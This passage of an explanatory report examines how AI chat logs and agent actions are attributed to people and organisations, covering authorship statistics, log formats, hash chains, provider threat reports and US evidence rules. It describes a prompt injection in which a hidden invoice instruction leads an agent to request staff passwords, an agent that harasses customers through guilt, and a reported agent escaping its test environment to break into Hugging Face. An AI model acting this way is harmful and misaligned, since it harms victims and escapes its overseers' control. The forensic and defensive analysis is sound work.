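In the example above, a match is certain if Dana is the author and has a 1% chance if she isn't, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. A linguist would say that the match is 100 times more probable if Dana wrote the prompt than if someone else did. The linguist would not say that Dana is 99% likely to be the author, because that depends on who else could have written it. To get that answer, a judge or jury has to combine the ratio with the other evidence:

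odds after the comparison = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

If the three residents were equally likely beforehand to be the author, the odds that it was Dana were 1 to 2, and a likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 50 to 1. If Dana were known only to be one of 1.2 billion users, the same ratio would raise the odds to only about 1 to 12 million.

As in the Molina case, the result depends heavily on who the "someone else" is. A ratio that compares Dana with the average English speaker would help little in deciding whether Dana or Marco wrote the chat.

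Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, describe the likelihood ratio as the endorsed standard across forensic science, but say its use for comparing texts is still at an early stage. Their method, LambdaG, hides a text's topic by replacing topic words with their parts of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then learns the grammatical habits in the suspect's known writing and in samples by other people. For each word of the disputed text, it calculates how much more predictable that word is from the suspect's habits than from other people's, and adds up the results.

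The raw totals greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. Likelihood ratios are often written as powers of ten, so a score of 4 means 10,000 to 1, and many of LambdaG's raw scores fell between 50 and 100. Barlow and colleagues attribute this to repetition, because the method counts a writer's tenth use of a favourite phrase as new evidence. Repetition also helps impostors who overuse their victim's habits. When Jamie Starbuck wrote messages as his wife, Debbie, he copied her frequent use of semicolons and used even more of them than she did.

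Examiners therefore have to calibrate the scores, which means adjusting them until they agree with results on pairs of texts whose authors are known. A well-calibrated weather forecaster is one for whom it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), an earlier evaluation of LambdaG, argues that plain accuracy is a poor test here because it treats a hesitant right answer and a confident one alike. Researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, instead:

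Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for pairs by the same author + average of log₂(1 + LR) for pairs by different authors].

A perfect method scores 0, and a method that always gives a ratio of 1, which is no use to the court, scores 1. Confident mistakes raise the score a lot. For example, a ratio of 1,000 in favour of the wrong person adds about 10 to the sum that is divided by the number of pairs to get the second average.

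Barlow and colleagues tested LambdaG with three forms of calibration on fifteen collections of English text. With thousands of words of office email from each writer, LambdaG reached a Cllr of 0.05 or below under all three. On the twelve collections where they did not vary text length, it did best on online chat logs, at 0.22 to 0.25, and much worse on TripAdvisor reviews, at 0.76 to 0.78. The chat-log result is encouraging for short, informal writing, but those chats were between people, not with a model. For text messages, the method generally needed at least 200 tokens (words and punctuation marks) each of disputed and known writing to do well, and 200 tokens is about five times the combined length of the two prompts in the payroll conversation.

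It is also difficult to get writing samples known to come from each resident. Two years of prompts from Dana's account would be a large sample, but if Marco and the lodger sometimes used the account, some of the prompts are theirs. Text messages from each resident's own phone are more likely to be that person's writing, although people write differently to friends and to chatbots. Barlow and colleagues say that the texts used to calibrate and check a method should resemble those in the case as closely as possible. US judges may also ask for a method's error rate before they let a jury hear evidence based on it.

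### The test that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether writing style can distinguish people who share an account. They would recruit several hundred households and small offices, record who was typing in each session and, with everyone's consent, ask the provider for the logs. Participants would use the chatbot as usual, including pasting, translating and polishing their prompts with AI, and would provide samples of their ordinary texts and emails.

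The examiners would then receive one short conversation at a time, with no account details, and a writing sample from each person who could have typed it. In some trials the true author would be someone else, so the right answer would be "none of them." Some conversations would be months newer than the samples, because Pham and colleagues found that matching generally gets harder as the time between the two grows.

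The researchers would publish the Cllr and the false match rate separately for strangers and for people who live or work together. To show with reasonable confidence that the false match rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 independent wrong pairs with no false matches. If the Cllr for people who share a home were close to 1, writing style could not help a court choose between Dana and Marco, even if it reliably distinguished each of them from a stranger.

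## Whether the account's user wrote what the log contains

Comparing the payroll request with samples from Dana, Marco and the lodger only makes sense if one person wrote and typed it. A log can also contain text that the user copied from elsewhere, pages that a program fetched, and requests that software sent while the user was asleep. The problem is worst with agents, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent sends the model far more text than its user types, and all of it reaches the provider under the user's account.

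### Pasted text and the "user" label

Websites and apps can detect when somebody pastes text, so a provider could mark the pasted passages. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, apparently doesn't. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that employers can collect the time and length of each prompt and, if they switch it on, the text, but it lists no field for pasting. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, summarises ChatGPT's message log for large organisations as covering the author, model, tools used, content and "client surface" (the website or app), and doesn't mention pasting either.

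Investigators can sometimes tell from a prompt's length and timing that it was pasted rather than typed. If a 3,000-character prompt arrives 20 seconds after the previous answer, the user entered 150 characters a second, and a very fast typist manages about 10, so somebody must have pasted it. This doesn't show who wrote the text, since people also paste their own drafts. The method is also useless for a twenty-word request.

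A log entry labeled "user" may not have been written by the account's user. Pearce, in *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line*, points out that Claude Code's transcripts store the results of the agent's tool use in lines of type "user". If the agent opens a web page about payroll fraud, the page's text can be labeled "user" too. The developer sg4tech warns that counting "user" entries in these transcripts mostly measures how much the agent used its tools, whereas OpenAI's Codex keeps tool results separate. An examiner who knows the format can filter out tool results, because each one carries its own marker. Claude Code's transcripts also have a field for what triggered an entry, according to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary*. A detective who only searches the file for "user" entries could miss both the marker and this field.

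### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an AI agent will read and follow them. If it does, the agent acts for the attacker under its user's account. To separate these instructions from the user's own, a provider can record every outside document the agent reads, store that text apart from the user's prompts, and run software that looks for attacks.

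Microsoft does much of this for its Copilot assistants. Its audit records distinguish prompts from responses, list the files, emails and sites that Copilot opened, and mark any in which software detected an injection. But the records do not store the full text of prompts and responses, so investigators have to fetch it with other tools, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. The absence of an injection mark is weaker evidence than its presence, because the software can only mark attacks it recognises.

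### Actions that follow hours after one request

Claude Code gives each prompt an identifier and attaches it to everything the agent does until the next prompt, so an employer can list all the activity that followed a request. But the identifier doesn't establish that the request caused that activity. If a web page misleads the agent two hours into a task, the resulting actions still carry the identifier of the user's prompt.

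Claude Code also records whether a person approved each action, a script decided, or the tool went ahead under existing settings. This is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but the labels can mislead. When Claude Code runs unattended, it labels an action allowed by a saved rule as permanently approved by the user, who may have made that choice weeks earlier. Until a recent version, it also recorded some failed permission requests as refusals by the user.

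Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined a different agent, OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers and can instruct through apps such as WhatsApp. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared the copies to see which files had changed. The richest evidence was the session transcripts, which contained the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and results, and sometimes part of the model's reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert suggest placing each action on a scale: directly instructed by the user, derived by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or impossible to determine from the evidence.

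The researchers found that OpenClaw doesn't save the exact text the model received before each decision. Providers such as Anthropic and Google release only summaries of a model's reasoning, which can omit what influenced the answer. Repeating the experiment isn't a reliable check either, because the same request produced different traces on different runs. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks.

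OpenClaw can also start helper agents to handle parts of a task. The main agent's instructions then appear in the helper's transcript as "user" messages, although no person wrote them.

### Scheduled tasks

For a scheduled task, the time in the log is when the software ran. If a schedule made Dana's agent send the payroll request at 9.40, a ticket stub showing that she was at the cinema then would prove very little about whether she was responsible. It is more useful to find out who created the schedule, when, and whether anybody changed it later.

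OpenClaw keeps one file that defines its scheduled jobs and others that record each run, so an examiner can find activity that did not follow a recent request. According to Elastic, ChatGPT's enterprise logs also record who set up the triggers that start an organisation's custom agents, and which user or agent acted. But when Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, runs a scheduled task in the cloud, it sends an employer's monitoring system only metadata, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The employer would see that a task ran, but not the text it sent.

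### Somebody else in the session

A sudden change of connection or browser can be a sign that someone is using a stolen login. ChatGPT's enterprise sign-in log contains the IP address, approximate location, browser details and a TLS fingerprint, which reflects how a piece of software sets up an encrypted connection. Two sign-ins with different fingerprints probably came from different software, though an update can also change the fingerprint.

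Elastic lists these fingerprints for sign-in events, not for individual messages. To detect a thief using a copied session token, a provider would have to store the fingerprint with each message. This would still fail if Marco used Dana's open browser or an intruder controlled her laptop remotely. The provider could require a face or fingerprint scan before a sensitive request, which would at least show that Dana was present a few seconds before the request.

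### An email that Dana did not ask for

Suppose Dana uses an agent with access to her files and email. At 7.15 she asks it to go through her unpaid invoices and follow up where necessary, then leaves for the cinema. One invoice, which a stranger had emailed to her, contains hidden instructions for AI agents to ask the hospital's staff for their passwords. At 9.40 the agent writes and sends the payroll email.

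The provider's log correctly shows that the account, laptop and prompt were Dana's, and it links the email to that prompt. An entry from 9.39 containing the text of the invoice clears her. If the provider stored that text and labelled it as the contents of a file, an examiner could see that the instruction came from the invoice. If the record contains only Dana's prompt and the agent's email, she looks like a fraudster who phrased her request carefully.

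A prosecutor might reply that Dana planted the hidden text herself to create an excuse. The provider's log can't rule this out, because it would contain the same text whoever wrote it. Her email company's records could show when the invoice arrived and from which address. If thirty other suppliers received the same invoice that week, it becomes very unlikely that Dana planted the text. The prosecutor's case becomes much stronger if the file never arrived by email and Dana's laptop shows that she edited it that afternoon.

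Gruber and Hilgert's scale doesn't fit this case well. Dana's instructions would cover a polite payment reminder, and a threatening one might be the agent's interpretation of "follow up". But the scale has no category for the password email, which followed an order from a third party.

Agents can also do harm without any attacker. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that a company has told to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that making customers feel guilty works well, and ends up harassing them. The paper also describes a real incident in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the test. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic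 that it came from OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

In such cases, the provider sees what the agent sends to the model and what the model answers, but not what the agent then does elsewhere, while the victim sees those actions but not the account. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised investigator plant a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The provider then searches its logs from a narrow period for that phrase. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator was not trying to hide. If the operator rewrites incoming text, Chocron and colleagues instead use distinctive combinations of topic and tone, which are harder to remove without spoiling the agent's work.

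The method works because logs contain text that the user never wrote. It can identify the account behind an agent, but Dana's account would match whether she had planned the fraud or only asked about invoices.

### Copies that somebody could have altered

All of these problems can arise even when the log is accurate. Police may also receive an altered copy, and how likely that is depends on who has held it.

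| Copy of the chat | Who could have changed it | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Anyone with image-editing software, or anyone who altered the page before capturing it | The conversation in the account itself |
| User's export | The account holder, or anyone who later handled the file | The provider's record |
| Copy on a phone or computer | Anyone with full access to the device, or malware on it | Other traces on the device, and the provider's record |
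| Provider's own record | Staff with access or an intruder; users can usually delete chats | An earlier copy held outside the company |

Screenshots are the weakest evidence because they are only pictures. An export looks more official but is hardly more reliable. ChatGPT exports arrive as a zip archive with the conversations in a file called conversations.json, according to instructions from the research group Epoch AI. Anyone with a text editor can edit that file. If Marco gave police an export of Dana's chats, they would want to compare it with OpenAI's version before relying on it.

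Copies on devices are harder to alter convincingly, and forensic researchers have started to study them. Shahid and Imteaj (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, looked for recoverable traces in OpenAI's desktop program. In a separate test, the practitioner ogmini (2025) used a simple command to extract a chat's messages from the program's local database. Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues studied six AI companion apps with more than 25 million combined downloads and found conversation logs in plain text, along with tokens that keep a user signed in. Plain text is convenient for an examiner, but someone who controls the phone can also edit it easily.

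Someone who edits the records has to change every trace consistently to avoid detection. Gruber and Hilgert note that a tool call in OpenClaw's running log but not in its transcript suggests that somebody tampered with the transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes running logs after 24 hours, so an examiner who seizes the laptop a week later probably can't compare the two.

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the only copy of the log is on their device. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) found complete, timestamped conversations in LM Studio, a program for running such models. Users of Ollama, a similar program, can delete its server logs or send them elsewhere. *LangurTrace* (2025) adds that applications of this kind may keep uploaded and model-generated files. A forged chat would be easier to detect if it did not match the document it supposedly produced.

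A provider's copy of the log is usually the most reliable because the suspect cannot edit it and the company rarely has a reason to, but it may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes transcripts on Anthropic's servers that include prompts, responses, tool activity and a verified user ID. The feature is in beta for Enterprise customers and excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions through other companies' clouds. For sessions on employees' own machines, Anthropic warns that it captures transcripts only while the customer has the feature switched on, and nobody can fill the gaps later.

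Two matching copies of a conversation are much better than one for showing that nobody edited the text, especially if different people held them. If Dana's phone and OpenAI's servers contain the same conversation, probably nobody edited either copy. The match doesn't show who typed the user's messages, because both copies came from the same session.

### How a hash chain exposes later edits

Companies can make edits to their logs easier to detect with a hash chain, which gives each entry a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing one entry therefore changes its fingerprint and all the later ones.

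A toy version is easy to check by hand. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number of letters in the new entry, and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, three entries give:

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in (6 letters) | 7 × 0 + 6 = 6 | 06 |
| Write payroll email (17 letters) | 7 × 6 + 17 = 59 | 59 |
| Write sign-in page (15 letters) | 7 × 59 + 15 = 428 | 28 |

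Suppose somebody later changes the second entry to "Write birthday email", which has 18 letters. Its fingerprint should now be 60, and the last fingerprint should be 35. The stored values are still 59 and 28, so an examiner who repeats the calculation finds that the mismatch starts at the second entry.

The toy would miss a change from "payroll" to "holiday", because both words have seven letters. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, where changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint and nobody has published a way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies this old idea to AI agents and traces it to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to prove when documents existed.

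A dishonest employee with control of the whole log could change the second entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the new chain would look intact. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends storing the latest fingerprint where the log's keeper cannot change it. If an outside body had stored the number 28, a rewritten log ending in 35 would not match, which would reveal the change. The same system can erase the text of old entries without breaking the chain, so a company could keep a promise to delete data and still prove that it had not altered what remained.

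OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes the logs it offers to Enterprise and Edu customers as "immutable, append-only" and says it retains them for 30 days. Customers have to trust OpenAI that the logs are unaltered unless they download them as they appear and keep their own copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that the operator runs itself. Free accounts like Dana's have no employer to keep a second copy.

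Even with an outside fingerprint, the chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the software chained them, not that the entries were true when they went in. *aiAuthZ*'s method would preserve the words "Write payroll email" in the same way whether Marco typed them, Dana pasted them or an agent read them in an invoice.

The chain can also be incomplete, because some events may never be recorded in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly does not promise completeness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and false entries in an agent's records. A hash chain on the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. In Dana's case, the dangerous omission would be the invoice, because the chain would still verify and the log would show only her prompt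 and the fraudulent email.

### What would settle who wrote the text

In Dana's case, investigators would need the full text the model received at 9.39, a label showing which parts came from a file, and the invoice itself from a source Dana doesn't control. They would also need to know whether a person or a saved rule approved the email. Claude Code and Copilot keep some of these records for business customers, but a case against the holder of a free account would depend on what the provider had kept for its own purposes.

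Researchers could test how reliable these logs are by staging sessions in which they know the source of every passage. Some sessions would include pasted drafts, hidden instructions, scheduled tasks or a second person at the keyboard. Examiners would try to identify each passage's source from the logs alone, and the researchers would count the examiners' mistakes separately for each kind of source. Gruber and Hilgert's method of copying the disk after every action would provide much of the evidence needed to check the examiners' answers, although they tested only one agent on one operating system.

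## How providers trace campaigns to groups, companies and governments

A provider looking at one payroll email can do little to tell Dana from Marco. If forty hospitals receive similar emails, the provider can compare the accounts that wrote them with each other and with its other accounts, which the police can't do. These comparisons are better at revealing a group than a person, and most of the threat reports that AI companies publish point to a group, a company or a government rather than to individuals.

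### From one flagged account to a cluster

An investigation often begins when software flags an account or a victim reports one. Staff look for other accounts that share something with it, such as a payment card, an IP address, a daily schedule or an unusual way of wording prompts. They group the accounts they think one actor runs into an account cluster. They then compare the cluster with evidence from outside the company, such as social media posts, other AI companies' records and security firms' reports on known groups. Staff often identify the actor through this comparison, because a shared card shows only that the accounts are linked.

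A shared feature is useful only if few unrelated accounts have it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the account behind the first payroll email signed up through a VPN server, and that 4,000 unrelated accounts signed up through the same server over a year. Treating the address alone as a link would pull all 4,000 into the cluster. If staff also require an account to have signed up in the same hour, and people sign up evenly over the 8,760 hours of the year, the expected number of unrelated accounts falls to

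4,000 × 1/8,760 ≈ 0.46.

If nine accounts pass both tests, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But people sign up more in the evenings, so staff would do better to count how many accounts joined through that server during similar hours.

Accounts in a cluster may belong to more than one user, even if none of them were linked by coincidence, because some services open accounts in bulk and resell access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its customers' requests. Payment cards and IP addresses would lead an investigator to the reseller, but the investigator would need the prompts to tell its customers apart. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive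 from hundreds of accounts.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

Rid and Buchanan (2015) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution comes in degrees, rather than being simply solved or unsolved, and that governments decide how much effort a case deserves and when the answer is good enough to act on. A provider makes similar choices. It can ban a cluster of accounts without knowing who runs it, but a government needs to know much more to impose sanctions.

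Rid and Buchanan also argue that uncertainty usually grows as the questions become more political. Analysts can often work out from files and logs how an intruder got in, but working out who ordered the intrusion, and why, depends more on assumptions. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources an investigator can draw on "aperture", and they think states with strong intelligence agencies have a large advantage here. An AI company can see activity on its own service very well but can see little of what happens inside a foreign ministry.

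Because attribution comes in degrees, Rid and Buchanan want public reports to use words of probability. US intelligence agencies define "likely" as a probability of 55–80%, which leaves a 20–45% chance that a "likely" claim is wrong. "High confidence" is a judgement about the quality of the evidence. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports discussed below use these terms without defining them, so "likely" may mean a higher probability in one company's reports than in the other's.

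### OpenAI's two Chinese clusters

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), people using the first cluster posed as Americans online and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. This is weak evidence that the accounts originated there, because people write Simplified Chinese and use VPNs in many countries.

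The work documents are better evidence. The users asked ChatGPT to polish reports on their own social media operations. They also uploaded a report that explained how to influence public opinion and create accounts that platforms would not detect. OpenAI concluded that they were "likely" on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It did not publish the documents or name the company or the provinces.

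The second cluster produced cartoons and comments against US tariffs. Its prompts used terms from Chinese police work, such as risk assessments of protests and of crowd movements in Shanghai, and one user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI judged that the cluster was probably supporting activity in line with the Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution the users belonged to. This is a much weaker claim than the one about the first cluster, because people can serve a government's interests without taking its orders.

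OpenAI also linked the second cluster to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. It could not do this from ChatGPT's logs, because none of those accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so it relied on public behaviour. One of the X accounts had reposted something the cluster wrote, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI said the two groups were "likely" part of the same network. One X account had also posted images used in an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI said this was not enough to prove a connection.

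News reports can leave out these distinctions. Fox 29 began *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (2026) by saying that OpenAI "is accusing a Chinese technology company", which sounds as if OpenAI had publicly identified the company and was sure of it.

OpenAI has an interest in the subject, since it needs data centres and was a target of the false claims. But some of its evidence can be checked independently. The X posts were public, and X appears, without prompting from OpenAI, to have suspended the accounts in the data-leak network that quoted the stranger's post. There is no such check on the claim about the company and its provincial clients.

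### The espionage report and its missing evidence

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes attacks on about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group, without qualifying the attribution as "likely". Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts, warning victims and working with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The group used Claude Code, which Anthropic estimated did 80–90% of the tactical work.

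Anthropic described the attacks in six phases but did not explain how it knew that the attackers were Chinese or worked for a state. The targets included technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers seem to have passed their access to other teams afterwards, as a large organisation might. These details would fit a spy agency from any of several countries equally well.

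Other common clues would probably have been weaker than usual. The attackers relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and Rid and Buchanan point out that widely used code is weak evidence of who is using it. Working hours can also help identify attackers. In a 2014 US indictment of five Chinese army officers, prosecutors noted that the hackers' control software was inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. But an AI agent can keep working while its operator sleeps. Anthropic could have looked instead at when humans approved each stage, which took them only minutes, but it did not publish those times.

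Security researchers fairly criticized the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack, such as IP addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files. Without these, other companies could not search their own networks for the same attackers, and security firms could not compare the group with ones they already tracked. Anthropic did notify victims privately and may have given them more information.

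However, indicators alone might not have settled whether the Chinese state was involved. A list of servers would help only if somebody had already tied the same servers to a government. The authorities may also have given Anthropic evidence that it could not publish.

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. Analysts use labels like this to track a pattern of activity, and they can assign one even when they have no idea who is behind it. The malware library Malpedia lists 37 such labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

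### How Microsoft put names to aliases

Microsoft got further with a network it calls Storm-2139, largely because it went to court. In late July 2024, the company found that someone was using its customers' stolen API keys to make banned images with OpenAI's models, including sexual images of celebrities. The network relayed its users' requests to Microsoft through its own proxy server, so Microsoft's records of the requests would have led first to those customers' accounts and the proxy.

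In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court. The court let it seize a website that the network depended on, and made the filings public in January 2025. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members then speculated about each other's identities in chat channels Microsoft was monitoring. Several suspected members emailed the company's lawyers to blame somebody else. One wrote about a man known as "Drago" and said that all of his information was public.

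In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says the names came from "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which one side can demand records from the other and, with a subpoena, from outside companies.

The evidence in Microsoft's announcement is weaker than the result suggests. For the developer known as "Fiz", it showed an anonymous post claiming that he had leaked his first name on two coding websites, and a LinkedIn profile with that first name. The post is unreliable because members were blaming each other, and someone else could have the same name. Records from a web host or payment company would be much more convincing, and Microsoft may have obtained them through the lawsuit. The complaint also alleges that the proxy kept its own log of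 users' prompts and saved their images on a rented computer in Virginia. If Microsoft obtained those files, it could have compared them with its own logs.

The attribution in this case varies a lot from person to person. Microsoft had identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. An alleged member in Austria appears only as "Sekrit". Four users who allegedly made harmful images are known by aliases, such as "dazz". Three others, who allegedly gained access but do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, are known only by country. The four named people were defendants in a civil case, and no court had tested Microsoft's claims about their identities when it filed the complaint.

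### The accusation that Chinese companies copied US models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions, citing IP addresses, request metadata (the data that accompanies a prompt), shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors.

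The companies allegedly bought access through resellers, which makes some of this evidence ambiguous. Anthropic reported that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, apparently to spread the traffic. A reseller that pays for its accounts and spreads requests among them would leave the same pattern for any customer. Some of the prompts were requests for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which narrows the list of possible customers, but several Chinese developers might want such answers.

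The case against DeepSeek in particular therefore depends heavily on the metadata. Anthropic wrote that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to "specific researchers at the lab", and that metadata in the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not name these people or describe the metadata. Email addresses in the requests that only employees could use would be strong evidence. A username in a file path would be weaker, since anyone who downloaded a Moonshot engineer's published code might send the same username to Claude.

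Security firms have identified organisations through individuals before. Rid and Buchanan describe how a researcher at CrowdStrike started with a hacker's alias, used registration data to find a real name, and then found the person's online photo album. Pictures labelled "office" led to a Chinese army building in Shanghai. CrowdStrike published this reasoning in 2014, so others could look for mistakes in it, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with its claim about the researchers.

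In MiniMax's case, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It had noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which makes the match stronger evidence than one found after the release. However, Anthropic did not publish its prediction in advance. It also reported that the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Any competitor copying Claude would want the newest model, so this is better evidence of the accounts' purpose than of who owned them.

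The US government first took up the accusations in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, CyberScoop reported. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted capabilities from US models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists which models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

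*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes the agencies as writing that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Saying that officials likely knew is a much weaker claim than saying they ordered it. The agencies also alleged that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If so, an account that Anthropic traced to one researcher may have had several users, as in the five-person office with one login.

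The agencies' agreement with Anthropic is strong corroboration if they had their own intelligence, such as intercepted messages, but it adds little new evidence if they relied mainly on records that Anthropic and other US companies gave them.

China's government replied the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

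The argument that distillation is a neutral technique is about whether distillation is wrong, not who ran the accounts. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate in general, and objects to fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms. The word "groundless" does cover who ran the accounts, but the ministry gave no detail to support it. However, a company would need to know which accounts and metadata Anthropic had in mind to rebut the charge in detail.

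| Report | Evidence stated | Level of attribution | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Stolen keys, the network's websites and code, chat messages, emailed tips | Four named people; others by alias or country | Two identities in the United States |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Targets and methods; nothing specific to China | A state-sponsored group | Basis for the link to China, technical indicators, victims' names |
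| Anthropic, February 2026 | IP addresses, metadata, payments, timing, other companies' observations | Three named companies; unnamed researchers | Researchers' names, the metadata itself |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Language, VPN use, work documents, police vocabulary, behaviour on X | One cluster to an unnamed company; the other to no organisation | Company's name, the documents |

### What publication or an outside audit would settle

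Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an attribution more credible, helps other defenders, and brings in new evidence. Members of Storm-2139, for example, began informing on each other once the lawsuit became public. Publication can also end an investigation early. When the security firm Kaspersky exposed a spying operation called Careto in 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. Providers also have reason to be cautious about publishing because a cluster may include prompts from a reseller's innocent customers.

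Even so, Anthropic could have publicly identified the servers GTG-1002 used once it had banned the accounts and warned the victims. Other firms could then have checked whether a group they already knew was using those servers. Providers could also define "likely" and list the explanations they rejected, with their reasons. For the distillation case, the list would include the possibility that a reseller produced the payment and timing patterns.

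To help establish whether the metadata points to DeepSeek's researchers, an outside auditor bound to secrecy could inspect Anthropic's original records and report whether they contain staff email addresses or only usernames. The auditor would need the raw logs, because a summary by Anthropic's investigators would already reflect their conclusion. Publishing the metadata would not settle the question, since outsiders would still have to trust that Anthropic had copied it correctly, and it could expose people's personal details.

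An auditor could also measure how often a provider's methods produce errors. Several teams would run harmless imitation campaigns, some through the same reseller and some with instructions to copy another team's habits. The provider's analysts would sort the accounts into clusters and name the team behind each one, without knowing the answers. The auditor would count how often they merged two teams, split one or named the wrong one. The auditor would also check whether the analysts' stated confidence matched their accuracy. If they called 40 attributions "likely" in the American sense, between 22 and 32 should be right.

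An audit of the logs would be much less useful for deciding whether a government was behind a campaign, because other people hold the orders and contracts that would show this.

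## How courts decide who wrote a chat

A US prosecutor who wants jurors to read Dana's payroll conversation must first show it to the judge and the defence, whereas a company can publish an attribution without releasing the evidence, as Anthropic did with the Chinese espionage campaign. The judge decides whether there is enough evidence of the log's authenticity to show it to the jury, whether the rule against hearsay excludes any of it, and whether any expert who interprets it uses a reliable method. The jurors then decide what the log proves. The Federal Rules of Evidence set these tests in federal courts, and most states have similar rules.

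### Authentication depends on what the prosecutor claims

Under Rule 901, a party that offers an item must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item "is what the proponent claims it is", so the evidence needed depends on the claim. OpenAI's records may be enough if the prosecutor claims only that Dana's account sent the request and received the payroll email, but a claim that Dana typed the request requires evidence about Dana herself.

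The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not that Dana wrote the request, which is a low standard. The 56% in the opening example would be enough at this stage. If investigators had no evidence favoring any one of the three residents, each would have about a one-in-three chance of being the author, and the judge should not let the prosecutor present the request as Dana's.

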